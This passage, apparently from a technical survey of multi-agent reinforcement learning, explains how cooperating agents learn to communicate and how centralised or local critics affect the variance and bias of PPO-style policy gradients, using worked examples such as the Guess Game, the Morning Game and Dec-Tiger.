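The same paper introduced differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). During training, the sender passes a real number directly into the receiver's network. The receiver's error then depends on the sender's weights, so backpropagation through the message can update them. After training, the agents round the number to a discrete symbol, so they need only the ordinary channel.

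DIAL is no longer independent learning. The argument that separate updates follow the team gradient used the fact that a teammate's action probabilities do not depend on agent 1's weights $\theta_1$. This holds for a sampled symbol, which is just part of agent 2's input once it arrives. But if the message is a differentiable function $m_1$ of agent 1's weights, agent 1's gradient gains an extra factor from agent 2's network:

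$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, m_1)}{\partial m_1}\;\frac{\partial m_1}{\partial \theta_1}.$$

Computing the gradient that DIAL passes through a message requires agent 2's weights, observation and action, so agent 1's update depends explicitly on agent 2's policy. This makes DIAL a coordination mechanism. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to such methods for this reason, arguing that they effectively treat several agents as one.

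### The Guess Game

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) defines a one-step task that isolates the effect of messages. Each of two agents observes a random bit, $b_1$ or $b_2$, and chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 10 if both agents choose the other's bit, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise.

Let $x_i$ be +1 if agent $i$'s action matches the other's bit and −1 if it does not. The reward is then $5x_1 + 5x_2$. Without messages, agent 1's action can depend only on $b_1$ and its own random choices. Since $b_2$ is independent of both, agent 1 matches it exactly half the time and $x_1$ averages 0. The same is true of agent 2, so every pair of policies earns 0 on average. The agents' policies affect only how the reward varies around 0. For example, if both always repeat their own bit, they earn 10 when the bits agree and −10 when they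 differ.

A better critic cannot help, because it shapes the training signal but does not choose actions. Since all pairs of policies have the same average return, the true gradient is zero everywhere. Lyu and colleagues ran the game 40 times per method and found no benefit from a centralised critic. They calculate that, under random play, a critic that evaluates the joint action gives values of 10, 0 or −10 with a variance of 50, whereas a local critic always gives 0. This variance does not directly apply to MAPPO, whose critic evaluates situations rather than joint actions.

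If each agent truthfully sends its one bit and guesses the bit it receives, the team earns 10 every time. The messages must arrive before the agents act. In many implementations, including RIAL, a message reaches the receiver one step after it is sent, so the game would need a messaging step before the guessing step.

### What full sharing solves

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved more generally that if messages are instant, error-free and carry no penalty, no communication policy beats sending every observation in full. An agent that has everyone's observations can work out what any other messaging scheme would have told each teammate, and act as it would have under that scheme.

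Full sharing also makes planning much easier. In general, deciding whether a team can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it. With free communication, the problem is exactly as hard as planning for a single agent with partial observations. If the pooled observations also reveal the state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

These theorems concern the best joint policy, which a designer could compute and give to the agents. Independent learners have no such designer, so even with full information their simultaneous choices can clash, as when the two agents had to pick different doors.

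If every agent broadcasts everything it observes, each agent's own critic receives all the observations, as MAPPO's centralised critic would. The choice between independent and centralised critics then makes little difference, unless the simulator can supply state information that no agent observes.

### Why a code is hard to learn

If the agents have to learn the messages, the one-bit solution to the Guess Game is harder to reach. Let $\sigma_1$ measure how informatively agent 1 sends: the probability that it sends symbol 1 when its bit is 1, minus the probability that it does so when its bit is 0. Let $\ell_2$ measure how closely agent 2 listens: the probability that it guesses 1 after receiving symbol 1, minus the probability that it does so after receiving symbol 0. Both lie between −1 and 1. Agent 2 then guesses correctly with probability $(1 + \sigma_1 \ell_2)/2$, and the expected reward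 in both directions together is

$$J = 5\,\sigma_1 \ell_2 + 5\,\sigma_2 \ell_1.$$

The truthful code sets all four numbers to 1 and earns 10. So does the reversed code, with all four at −1, in which each symbol means the opposite. The gradients for the first direction are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \sigma_1} = 5\,\ell_2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_2} = 5\,\sigma_1.$$

Agent 1 has no incentive to inform agent 2 if agent 2 ignores the messages ($\ell_2 = 0$), and agent 2 has no incentive to listen if agent 1 sends at random ($\sigma_1 = 0$). When $\ell_2$ and $\sigma_1$ are both zero, both expected gradients vanish. This is the uninformative-message equilibrium, and freshly initialised networks start close to it.

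Just off the equilibrium, the signal is tiny. Suppose agent 1 sends the right symbol 51% of the time, so $\sigma_1 = 0.02$. Agent 2 then earns 0.2 more on average by following the symbol than by doing the opposite, but the reward has a standard deviation of about 7. Agent 2 needs about 2,500 samples of each choice before the difference is as large as its standard error. The equilibrium is still unstable in this game, because a small positive $\sigma_1$ pushes $\ell_2$ up, which in turn pushes $\sigma_1$ up. With enough data, the agents should drift into one of the codes.

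In other tasks, agents can get stuck at the equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 can decline to guess for a guaranteed reward of 1, while a right guess earns 5 and a wrong one loses 5. Following the message pays $5\sigma_1$ on average, so declining is better unless agent 1 sends the right symbol more than 60% of the time. As long as agent 2 declines, agent 1's symbols have no effect on the reward. Agent 1's reward gradient is therefore zero, and any exploration bonus pulls its policy back towards random symbols. Eccles and colleagues argue more generally that if a task has a single deterministic best solution without messages, the listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random.

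Foerster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for RIAL in a game much like one direction of the Guess Game. Until a code exists, the sender's expected learning signal is zero whichever symbol it picks. The gradient that DIAL passes back to the sender depends on the receiver's own observation and action, so it does not average to zero.

### Early experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through a light switch. One of them must correctly announce that everyone has visited. With three agents, every method found the optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, including RIAL with separate networks. With four agents, RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without messages. In a harder task, where each agent had to convey a handwritten digit to its partner at one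 bit per step, DIAL succeeded but RIAL did not learn.

The speaker-listener task of Lowe and colleagues (2017) became the best-known example of the problem. The target is one of three coloured landmarks, the speaker can send a signal at every step, and the reward depends on the listener's distance from the target. The success rates of 84% and 17% given earlier come from a wider comparison after 25,000 episodes:

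| Learning method | Critic | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, the paper's own method | Centralised | 84.0% |
| DDPG, the method it extends | Local | 32.0% |
| TRPO, the predecessor of PPO | Local | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | Local | 17.2% |

With DDPG, the speaker repeated one symbol and the listener walked to the middle of the landmarks, which is the safe option here, as declining is in the modified Guess Game. The comparison between MADDPG and DDPG is the most informative because they differ mainly in what the critic receives. However, the ordinary methods did learn when the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step, or when agents and landmarks always started in the same evenly spread positions. The difficulty therefore comes partly from the long path between a signal and its effect on the reward.

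In later experiments by Yu and colleagues, however, IPPO ended only slightly below MAPPO on this task and on Reference. Over ten seeds, it also matched or beat the centralised methods that do not use PPO, including MADDPG. These results make it hard to argue that the tasks require a centralised critic. The 2017 failures are still good evidence that independent learners can fall into the uninformative equilibrium, but a well-tuned independent learner can also escape it, at least with two agents and a handful of landmarks.

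Eccles and colleagues tried to push agents out of it without centralising anything. They added two terms to the agents' losses:

- **A signalling bias for the speaker.** It rewards a message policy that uses all symbols about equally often overall but picks fairly predictable ones in any given situation.
- **A listening bias for the listener.** It rewards a large difference between the listener's action probabilities with the messages and with zeros in their place.

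Each agent computes its term from its own policy and experience, so the learners stay independent. The paper tested the biases on two tasks with 50 runs per setting. In the first, a speaker and a listener each observe a handwritten digit, and the listener must name the sum of the two. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find the treasure but not reach it, and the other can reach it but must search tunnel by tunnel.

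| Added bias | Digit sum: runs that learned to communicate | Treasure Hunt: runs that learned to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

As the theory predicted, the speaker's potential gain from communicating rose before the listener's with the listening bias and after it with the signalling bias. In many Treasure Hunt runs, the agents still learned a poor code, in which the finder reported on only one tunnel and left the other agent to search the rest. Rewarding the speaker instead for influencing the listener, which it can do without telling the listener anything true, produced no successful runs on the digit task.

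Of these learning-to-communicate results, only those of Yu and colleagues used PPO. The 2016 methods used Q-learning, and Eccles and colleagues used plain policy gradients and an actor-critic method.

### PPO with learned messages

*HAMMER* (Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training messages within a PPO system. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and a central agent that observed everything sent each of them a single number. When the central agent learned its messages with PPO from the team reward, the team did only slightly better than agents without messages. It did much better when the receivers' gradients flowed back into the messages. Gupta and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the shared reward, which penalises a good message if the receiver misreads it, as in Reference, or if the messages to other agents were bad.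 *HAMMER* differs from the naive extension because it has a central agent.

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest positive result for the naive extension itself. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid that contains two items. Each agent sees the score of only one item and cannot see the other agent, and they succeed only if they pick up the higher-scoring item together. At each step, an agent sends one of four symbols. Each agent runs ordinary PPO with its own network and memory, and there is no centralised critic. The agents succeeded in more than 95% of episodes, both in this game and in one where they had to collect items in the order they appeared. Independent PPO can therefore learn a working code from a shared reward alone, in a small world with short episodes.

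Chauhan and Bera (*Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, 2026) ran the most controlled comparison, training pairs of simulated robots with PPO on 25 seeds per condition. One robot observed a hidden variable with four possible values, and the other had to act on it. Every finite channel carried exactly two bits per decision, enough to identify the value. In one arena, a drone saw which of four sectors held the goal and a ground vehicle had to drive there. In another, two robot arms moved a shared bar to a target that only one arm observed, and the other arm received no information about the bar's position.

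| Channel | Drone and vehicle: success | Two arms: success |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.000 | 0.494 |
| Scripted two-bit message | 0.999 | 0.936 |
| RIAL (messages as actions) | 0.998 | 0.691 |
| DIAL-style (gradients through the message) | 0.983 | 0.562 |

Learned messages worked almost perfectly for the drone and the vehicle. For the two arms, the DIAL-style channel was statistically indistinguishable from no messages, although the arms nearly solved the task with a scripted message of the same size. RIAL did better than no messages but far worse than the scripted sender. In a third arena, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and messages made no difference because the robot that could not observe the target could feel where its partner was pulling.

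The scripted and learned senders had the same four symbols, so the size of the channel cannot explain the gap. Chauhan and Bera then initialised the DIAL-style team with the weights of a receiver that had already trained with the scripted sender, and success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. The agents could represent and maintain a good code but had trouble finding one. When a sensible starting code is available, a plausible remedy is to train the receiver on fixed messages before letting the sender learn.

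The pattern across the first two arenas fits the argument about safe alternatives. The arms succeeded about half the time without messages, so a receiver could act reasonably while ignoring them. The vehicle had much less to fall back on. This explanation is only tentative, because the arenas also differ in their robots and tasks.

Passing gradients through messages beat learning the messages from reward in 2016 and in *HAMMER*, but not in these results. The biases of Eccles and colleagues did not help on the drone task either, where they reached 0.931 against 0.983 for the DIAL-style channel. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), learned messages were sensitive to the training settings, and a bonus for messages that changed the recipient's value estimate either destabilised learning or had no effect. A designer who knows what the receiver needs should set the message in advance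 instead of having the agents learn it.

### What extra inputs cost

Fixed messages usually help when they contain something the receiver lacks. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) compares four communication modes with PPO and finds that agents that share their observations generally perform better. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) uses a network that learns how to pass and combine messages over several hops. Without any centralised information, this network matches and often exceeds strong methods with centralised training on SMAC, simulated football and robot control. These results show what communication can achieve, but the network is much more elaborate than appending messages to observations, so the simpler method may not do as well.

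Added inputs can also lower performance. In the landmark task of Gupta and colleagues, one agent's observation has 18 numbers and all three together have 54. At the same size per agent, a policy that received the observations of a 27-agent team would have 486 inputs. Agents that received all the observations performed far worse than agents that received only their own. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to information overload. This explanation is likely, because the agents could already observe each other's positions and gained little from the additions. Identical inputs to the agents' shared network, the problem described earlier, may also have contributed. A random message, which adds one useless number, lowered performance only slightly.

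Tan's 1993 warning that extra sensory information can interfere with learning has therefore held up, although the damage depends on how much information the agents add and how relevant it is. In a student project, *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Environments*, twenty pistons in a row were trained using PPO with shared weights to push a ball across an arena. Teams with messages solved the task, but the team without them did not. Pistons did best when they received messages from three to five neighbours, and worse with one neighbour or the whole team.

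When the channel is narrow, what agents send matters more than how much they send. Chauhan and Bera prove that the best message summarises what the receiver needs to choose its action, rather than what the sender observes. In their tests, codes designed to reconstruct the state lost 47% of the value of communication at the same number of bits. In the speaker-listener task, this means sending only the colour of the target.

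Learned messages add noise, because PPO samples symbols at random just as it samples actions. Suppose both agents in the Guess Game have found the truthful code but still pick the wrong symbol 5% of the time and misread 5% of what they receive. Then all four numbers in the formula for $J$ equal 0.9, and the team earns 8.1 instead of 10. With fixed truthful messages and the same misreading, it would earn 9. The symbols' meanings also change while the sender is learning, so the receiver has to keep relearning them.

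### Testing whether the agents use their messages

A high return does not prove that messages contribute to it, since the agents may have learned to do without them. For messages to contribute, they must depend on what the sender observes (positive signalling), and the receiver's actions must depend on the messages (positive listening).

Eccles and colleagues measure signalling by the mutual information between an agent's messages and its history, $H(m) - H(m \mid x)$. This is the uncertainty about the message minus the uncertainty that remains once the sender's history $x$ is known. It is zero for a sender that always repeats one symbol or sends symbols at random. They measure listening by the divergence between the receiver's action probabilities with and without messages.

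Training a small classifier on recorded episodes needs less compute. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) predicts a receiver's actions from the messages it received, and a sender's actions from the messages it sent. High accuracy counts as evidence that the agents use the messages. But if both agents observe the same prey, the messages will predict the receiver's actions even when the receiver ignores them. Signalling measures don't establish that receivers use messages either. Chauhan and Bera point to earlier work in which senders were consistent although their messages had no causal effect on the receiver.

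Changing the messages and observing the effect avoids this problem. After 100 steps of Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues overrode the channel with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the collecting agent then took 36 steps on average to reach that tunnel, compared with 101 when the channel was left alone, so the agent was clearly acting on the symbol.

Two simpler interventions work for almost any team. Muting replaces every incoming message with a constant, and scrambling replaces it with a message from another episode. In the Guess Game, either one reduces a trained team's average from 10 to 0. Scrambling is the fairer test because the receiver still gets the mix of symbols it met in training, whereas muting may give it inputs it never saw in training. Both tests measure how much the trained team relies on its messages, which can be more than the messages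 improve performance. Measuring that improvement requires training a second team without messages, using the same settings and several seeds. The two robot arms succeeded in 56% of episodes with DIAL-style messages and 49% without messages, a gain of only 7 percentage points.

A team can pass all these tests with a code that nobody else understands. Chauhan and Bera paired senders and receivers from different training runs of the drone task, and success fell from 0.980 to 0.144. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents failed when each played with a copy of itself. The formula for the Guess Game shows how this can happen. Training matches agent 1's sending to agent 2's listening and agent 2's sending to agent 1's listening, but nothing matches agent 1's sending to its own listening, so agent 1 may send the truthful code and expect the reversed one. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) found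 that pairs that earned the maximum reward interpreted the signals differently from each other about half the time, and that such pairs could not adapt to new partners.

Parameter sharing removes the mismatch in the Guess Game because the same network sends and interprets the messages for both agents, so any code that works must be one it can interpret. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues kept the networks separate and trained each agent with several partners and, in some episodes, with itself. A private code does no harm if the same two robots always work together. If the operator expects to replace one or add a third, the robots should either use fixed messages or train with changing partners from the start.

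## What the critic contributes to learning

Messages change what an agent can act on. A critic does not, because agents never consult it when they choose actions. It influences the team only through the advantages that PPO computes during training, and it enters each advantage in two places. With $z_t$ as the critic's input, the one-step surprise is again $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(z_{t+1}) - V(z_t)$. Its last term is the baseline, the prediction against which PPO judges the outcome. The middle term is the bootstrap, an estimate that stands in for rewards still to come. Adding up the surprises with the GAE weights and collecting terms gives

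$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma(1-\lambda)\, V(z_{t+l+1}) \,\big] - V(z_t).$$

In the earlier three-step example with $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of 0.47 is the sum of 0.90 from the reward, 0.07 from the bootstrapped estimates and −0.5 from the baseline.

The baseline always has full weight, while the bootstrap terms are scaled by $1-\lambda$ and so vanish at $\lambda = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the next step's estimate has a weight of only 0.05, but over a long episode the bootstrap weights add up to about 0.83. An error in the baseline only makes the updates noisier, but an error in the bootstrap terms can change which action the updates favour.

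### Why a baseline may use hidden information

Let $c$ be anything a critic might receive at step $t$: the state, the teammates' histories, even the actions the teammates choose at that moment. Agent $i$ draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)$ without access to $c$, so once $h_i$ is fixed, $c$ says nothing about which action it will draw. For any function $b(c)$, the baseline's contribution to agent $i$'s average gradient is therefore

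$$\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_i)\, b(c)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid h_i) = b(c) \sum_a \nabla \pi_i(a \mid h_i) = b(c)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The contribution is zero for every $h_i$ and $c$, so it is zero on average for any function $b$. With PPO the result is exact until clipping begins. Clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, so a different baseline can change which samples PPO clips.

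The proof fails if $c$ contains a consequence of the agent's action. In the extreme case, a critic that received agent $i$'s own action could predict that action's value exactly. Subtracting the prediction would leave every action with an average advantage of zero, and the agent would stop learning. Messages can cause a milder version of this problem. If agent 1's message reaches agent 2 before agent 2 moves, agent 2's move is partly a consequence of the message, so a baseline for the message must not depend on that move.

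### An example with hidden luck

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward of $X + Y$. $X$ is +10 or −10 at random, and only the critic gets it as an input. $Y$ is +1 if the agent takes action A and −1 if it takes action B. The policy has one adjustable weight, a logit, and picks each action with probability 0.5. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to the logit is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

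A local critic cannot predict $X$, so its baseline is the average reward, 0. A centralised critic's baseline is $X$. Each gradient sample is the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by the derivative:

| $X$ | Action | Reward | Sample with the local baseline | Sample with the centralised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | A | 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| +10 | B | 9 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| −10 | A | −9 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
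| −10 | B | −11 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns average 0.5, the true gradient, but the variance is 25 with the local baseline and 0 with the centralised one. With the local baseline, it takes 100 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient, while the centralised baseline gives the exact gradient from one sample. The centralised variance is zero only when the policy picks A half the time. If it picks A 80% of the time, the variance is 16.2 with the local baseline and 0.23 with the centralised one.

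In a longer task, $X$ might be a lucky starting position or the situation of a teammate on the far side of the map. Such luck affects a local critic's advantages even when the resulting reward comes several steps after the action. An accurate centralised critic removes it completely, because its baseline and every bootstrapped estimate account for $X$.

The policy does not need $X$ here, since A is better whatever the value of $X$. A message containing $X$ would still speed up learning in the naive extension, because the agent's own critic would receive $X$ as input.

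### When the critic supplies the learning signal

The best-known theory of centralised critics seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that replace the sampled return with a critic's estimate of the chosen action's value, so each gradient sample is $Q\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. A decentralised critic's estimate, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, depends only on agent $i$'s history and action, while a centralised critic's estimate, $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, depends on the histories and actions of all agents.

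Suppose both critics are accurate. The local value is then the average of the joint value over everything agent $i$ does not know:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so averaging over the other agents' histories and actions gives the same result before or after multiplying by it. A centralised critic and a decentralised one therefore produce the same expected gradient. This means a centralised critic cannot be expected to help independent learners find the best joint action in games such as the Climb Game, where each agent's part of that action earns a low reward unless the other agent also plays its part.

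The variances do differ. For each policy weight $\theta$, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{Var}[\text{centralised}] - \text{Var}[\text{decentralised}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,\big(\partial_\theta \log \pi_i\big)^2\Big] \ge 0.$$

A centralised critic's gradient samples are at least as noisy as a decentralised critic's, because its values still vary with the teammates' histories and actions after agent $i$'s own are fixed. The 2021 proof relies on histories of a fixed length. Lyu and colleagues dropped this restriction in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which also includes their 2022 results on critics that receive the state.

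"Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the variance result with the Morning Game, in which two agents make breakfast. Agent 1 picks cereal or pickles and agent 2 picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If both agents choose at random, an accurate decentralised critic always gives agent 1 a value of 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. A centralised critic gives cereal 3 or 0 and pickles 0 or 1, depending on agent 2's choice. The two critics give the same values on average, but the centralised critic's values vary more.

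PPO does not use either signal. It starts from the sampled reward and subtracts an estimate of $V$. The Morning Game has no state or observations, so IPPO and MAPPO both subtract the average reward, 1, and their updates are identical. The gradient samples for agent 1, with a single logit as before, are:

| Learning signal | Cereal, milk | Cereal, vodka | Pickles, milk | Pickles, vodka | Variance |
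|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised action value | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Centralised action value | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| Sampled reward minus 1 (IPPO and MAPPO) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 |

All three rows average 0.25.

### How the two results fit together

If the $X + Y$ example is rerun with action values as the signal, an accurate decentralised critic gives A a value of +1 and B a value of −1, since $X$ averages out. Every gradient sample is then 0.5, with no variance. A centralised critic gives $X + Y$, and the gradient variance is 25. This reverses the earlier result, although the game and the information are the same.

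The difference comes from where $X$ enters the calculation. A sampled return already contains $X$ because it was part of the reward, and only a critic that receives $X$ can subtract it. A decentralised action value averages out $X$, so replacing it with a centralised value puts $X$ back. For any method, it therefore matters whether the critic's output is the learning signal or is subtracted from a sampled return.

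PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ mostly subtracts the critic's estimate from sampled rewards, at least for rewards in the near future, though its bootstrap terms also put the critic's estimates into the signal. The variance theorem therefore does not predict that MAPPO will be noisier than IPPO. Nor does it exactly describe all of Lyu and colleagues' own experiments, since, as they point out, practical actor-critic methods usually learn $V$ and compute one-step advantages from it. The result about equal expected gradients is more robust. If the critics are accurate and receive full histories, replacing a local critic with a centralised one does not change PPO's average first gradient step on a batch, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

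### Critics that receive only the state

In a simulator, the critic can use the true state instead of the agents' histories, which are usually much longer. This adds no bias to the policy gradient if the critic serves only as a baseline, because the current state is not a consequence of the action about to be taken. If the method also bootstraps from the critic, the gradient can be biased.

Lyu and colleagues demonstrate the problem on Dec-Tiger, a standard benchmark. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents can each listen or open a door. When both listen, the team's reward is −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door ends the episode. The reward is 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors.

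Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that their own observations favour, guessing if they heard one of each. Each agent picks the safe door 85% of the time, so the opening is worth

$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.175$$

on average. With two rounds of listening and no discounting, the episode is worth −16.175.

The state is just the tiger's position, which never changes. The agents pass through the same state three times, listening on two occasions and opening a door on the third. A critic that receives only the state cannot tell these occasions apart. Its value for listening has to satisfy

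$$Q = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,Q + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-12.175),$$

which gives −18.175. This is the value for a team that, after each round of listening, listens again with probability 2/3. The true value at the start is −16.175.

The gap becomes much larger later. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they can be 99.9% sure it is there, and opening the right-hand door together is worth 19.93. Lyu and colleagues also give 19.93 as the value of listening once more before opening, but this leaves out the listening cost of 2, so the correct figure is 17.93. The state-only critic values listening at −18.175 after any history.

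Bootstrapping carries this error into the policy. Listening does not move the tiger, so a state-only critic gives the same estimate before and after it. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of listening is therefore exactly −2, the reward for listening, however much the agents learned from it. As $\lambda$ rises, actual rewards replace the bootstrapped estimates and the bias shrinks, disappearing at $\lambda = 1$. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, concludes that state-only critics are unsound in partially observable tasks in general and could be arbitrarily bad. They can still work well when agents lose little by acting only on their latest observation, as on many SMAC maps, because the state then determines most of what matters about the history.

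The remedy is to give the critic the agents' histories and the state together. Averaging its values over the states that are possible given a history recovers the correct value for that history:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\,\big].$$

The expected gradient is therefore correct. When the policy learns from the critic's action values, the state adds variance, just as teammates' histories do. Lyu and colleagues accordingly rank the history-and-state critic as the noisiest of the three unbiased designs, followed by the joint-history critic and then the local critic.

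Lyu and colleagues trained agents on Dec-Tiger with either a local critic or a centralised history critic, so the comparison tests the effect of variance rather than the bias of state-only critics. The local critic did better over 20 runs per method. Agents with the centralised critic learned not to listen and to open an agreed door on the first step. This earns −15 on average, the midpoint of 20 and −50. Listening twice and then choosing separately earns slightly less, −16.175, so listening helps only if the agents become good at choosing the same door. Lyu and colleagues argue that noisier updates made the agents' policies too unstable for them to learn this coordination. The explanation fits the theorem, but the centralised critic could also have done worse because it learned its values less accurately.

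### Noise from teammates' actions

MAPPO's critic can correct for luck already present in the state or the histories, but not for teammates' choices at the same step, because it does not receive their current actions.

This noise grows with the team. Suppose each of $n$ agents contributes +1 or −1 to the team reward, depending on its own action, and all of them choose at random. The average reward is 0, so any accurate $V$ gives a baseline of 0. With one logit per agent, agent $i$'s gradient sample is

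$$0.5 + 0.5\, Y_i \sum_{j \ne i} Y_j,$$

where $Y_j$ is agent $j$'s contribution. The mean is 0.5 for any team size, but the variance is $(n-1)/4$. For 27 agents it is 6.5, so a typical sample is off by about five times the gradient.

A baseline may depend on teammates' actions, as long as agent $i$'s own action did not influence them. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), the 2017 method mentioned earlier, uses this freedom. Its critic estimates joint action values, and agent $i$'s advantage is

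$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

The sum is what the team would have earned on average if agent $i$ had drawn its action again while its teammates' actions stayed the same. The formula compares an agent's action with its alternatives, so the agent no longer gets credit for its teammates' good choices. As Amato explains, one network can output the values of all of agent $i$'s actions at once, given the others' actions, so the sum takes little computation. COMA originally used the state instead of the histories, which exposes it to the bias described above.

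In the example with $n$ agents, COMA's baseline cancels the teammates' contributions exactly, and every sample is 0.5. In the Morning Game, it leaves a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.31 for the sampled reward minus 1. This variance remains because agent 2's choice changes which of agent 1's actions is better, and subtracting a baseline cannot remove that effect.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, analysed how this noise depends on team size by comparing gradient estimates that use joint action values with estimates that use local ones. They assumed exact critics and policies that receive the full state. The variance of the joint advantage is at most the sum, over agents, of the variances of their individual advantages given everyone else's actions. From this they show that the excess variance of the joint estimate is of an order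 that grows linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with the size of those individual advantages. Because the policies receive the full state, all of this excess comes from teammates' random choices rather than from hidden information.

According to Kuba and colleagues, COMA reduces the noise caused by other agents but leaves the noise from the agent's own exploration. They derive a baseline that minimises the total variance. For a single policy weight, it is an average of the agent's action values weighted by the squared derivative of $\log \pi_i$:

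$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\,Q\,(\partial_\theta \log \pi_i)^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[\,(\partial_\theta \log \pi_i)^2\,\big]}.$$

Suppose the teammates' effect has already been removed, A is worth +1 and B is worth −1, and the agent picks A 80% of the time. COMA's baseline is the average value, 0.6, which gives gradient samples of 0.08 for A and 1.28 for B. The optimal baseline is −0.6, which gives the true gradient, 0.32, for both actions. The optimal baseline is closer to B's value because the rarer action moves the logit further, by 0.8 per unit of advantage compared with 0.2 for A, so an error in B's advantage changes the gradient sample more.

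Neural networks have too many weights to give each one its own baseline, so Kuba and colleagues approximated the formula. They report that the approximation made training more stable and improved the results of both COMA and multi-agent PPO on StarCraft battles and simulated robots. However, the method needs a critic that estimates joint action values, and standard MAPPO doesn't have one.

### Teammates outside the designer's control

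Sometimes a team includes members that the training algorithm does not control, such as robots from another manufacturer. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) study whether the critic should receive these teammates' observations during training. The learning agents' policies never receive them, and the number and type of uncontrolled teammates change from episode to episode.

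Their advantage estimates subtract the critic's value from an estimate of the return, as PPO's do. The baseline proof applies, because the learners choose their actions without access to the uncontrolled teammates' histories. With accurate critics, both versions are therefore unbiased. If both also use sampled returns, adding those histories to the critic changes the variance of the advantage of a given action by

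$$\text{Var}[\text{without}] - \text{Var}[\text{with}] = 2\,\text{Cov}(Q, V) - \text{Var}(V),$$

where $Q$ is the value of that action, $V$ is the average value under the current policy, and both vary with the uncontrolled teammates' histories. The extra input reduces the variance only if $Q$ and $V$ tend to rise and fall together, more precisely if their correlation exceeds half the ratio of $V$'s standard deviation to $Q$'s.

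A small game illustrates both outcomes. Two controlled and four uncontrolled agents each play 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward of 1 if all six match. In half of the episodes, each uncontrolled agent plays 0 with probability 0.9. In the other half, each plays 1 with probability 0.75. The two controlled agents always play the same number. The table gives the variance of the one-step advantage when they play 0.

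| How often the pair plays 0 | Baseline without teammates' histories | Baseline with them (teammates mostly 0 / mostly 1) | Variance without | Variance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.296 | 0.525 / 0.067 | 0.221 | 0.124 |
| 20% | 0.193 | 0.131 / 0.254 | 0.221 | 0.281 |

A team in which most partners play 0 is good for this action. If the pair usually plays 0, such a team is also good for the current policy, so the baseline rises with the reward. If the pair usually plays 1, the team is bad for the current policy, so the baseline falls when the reward rises.

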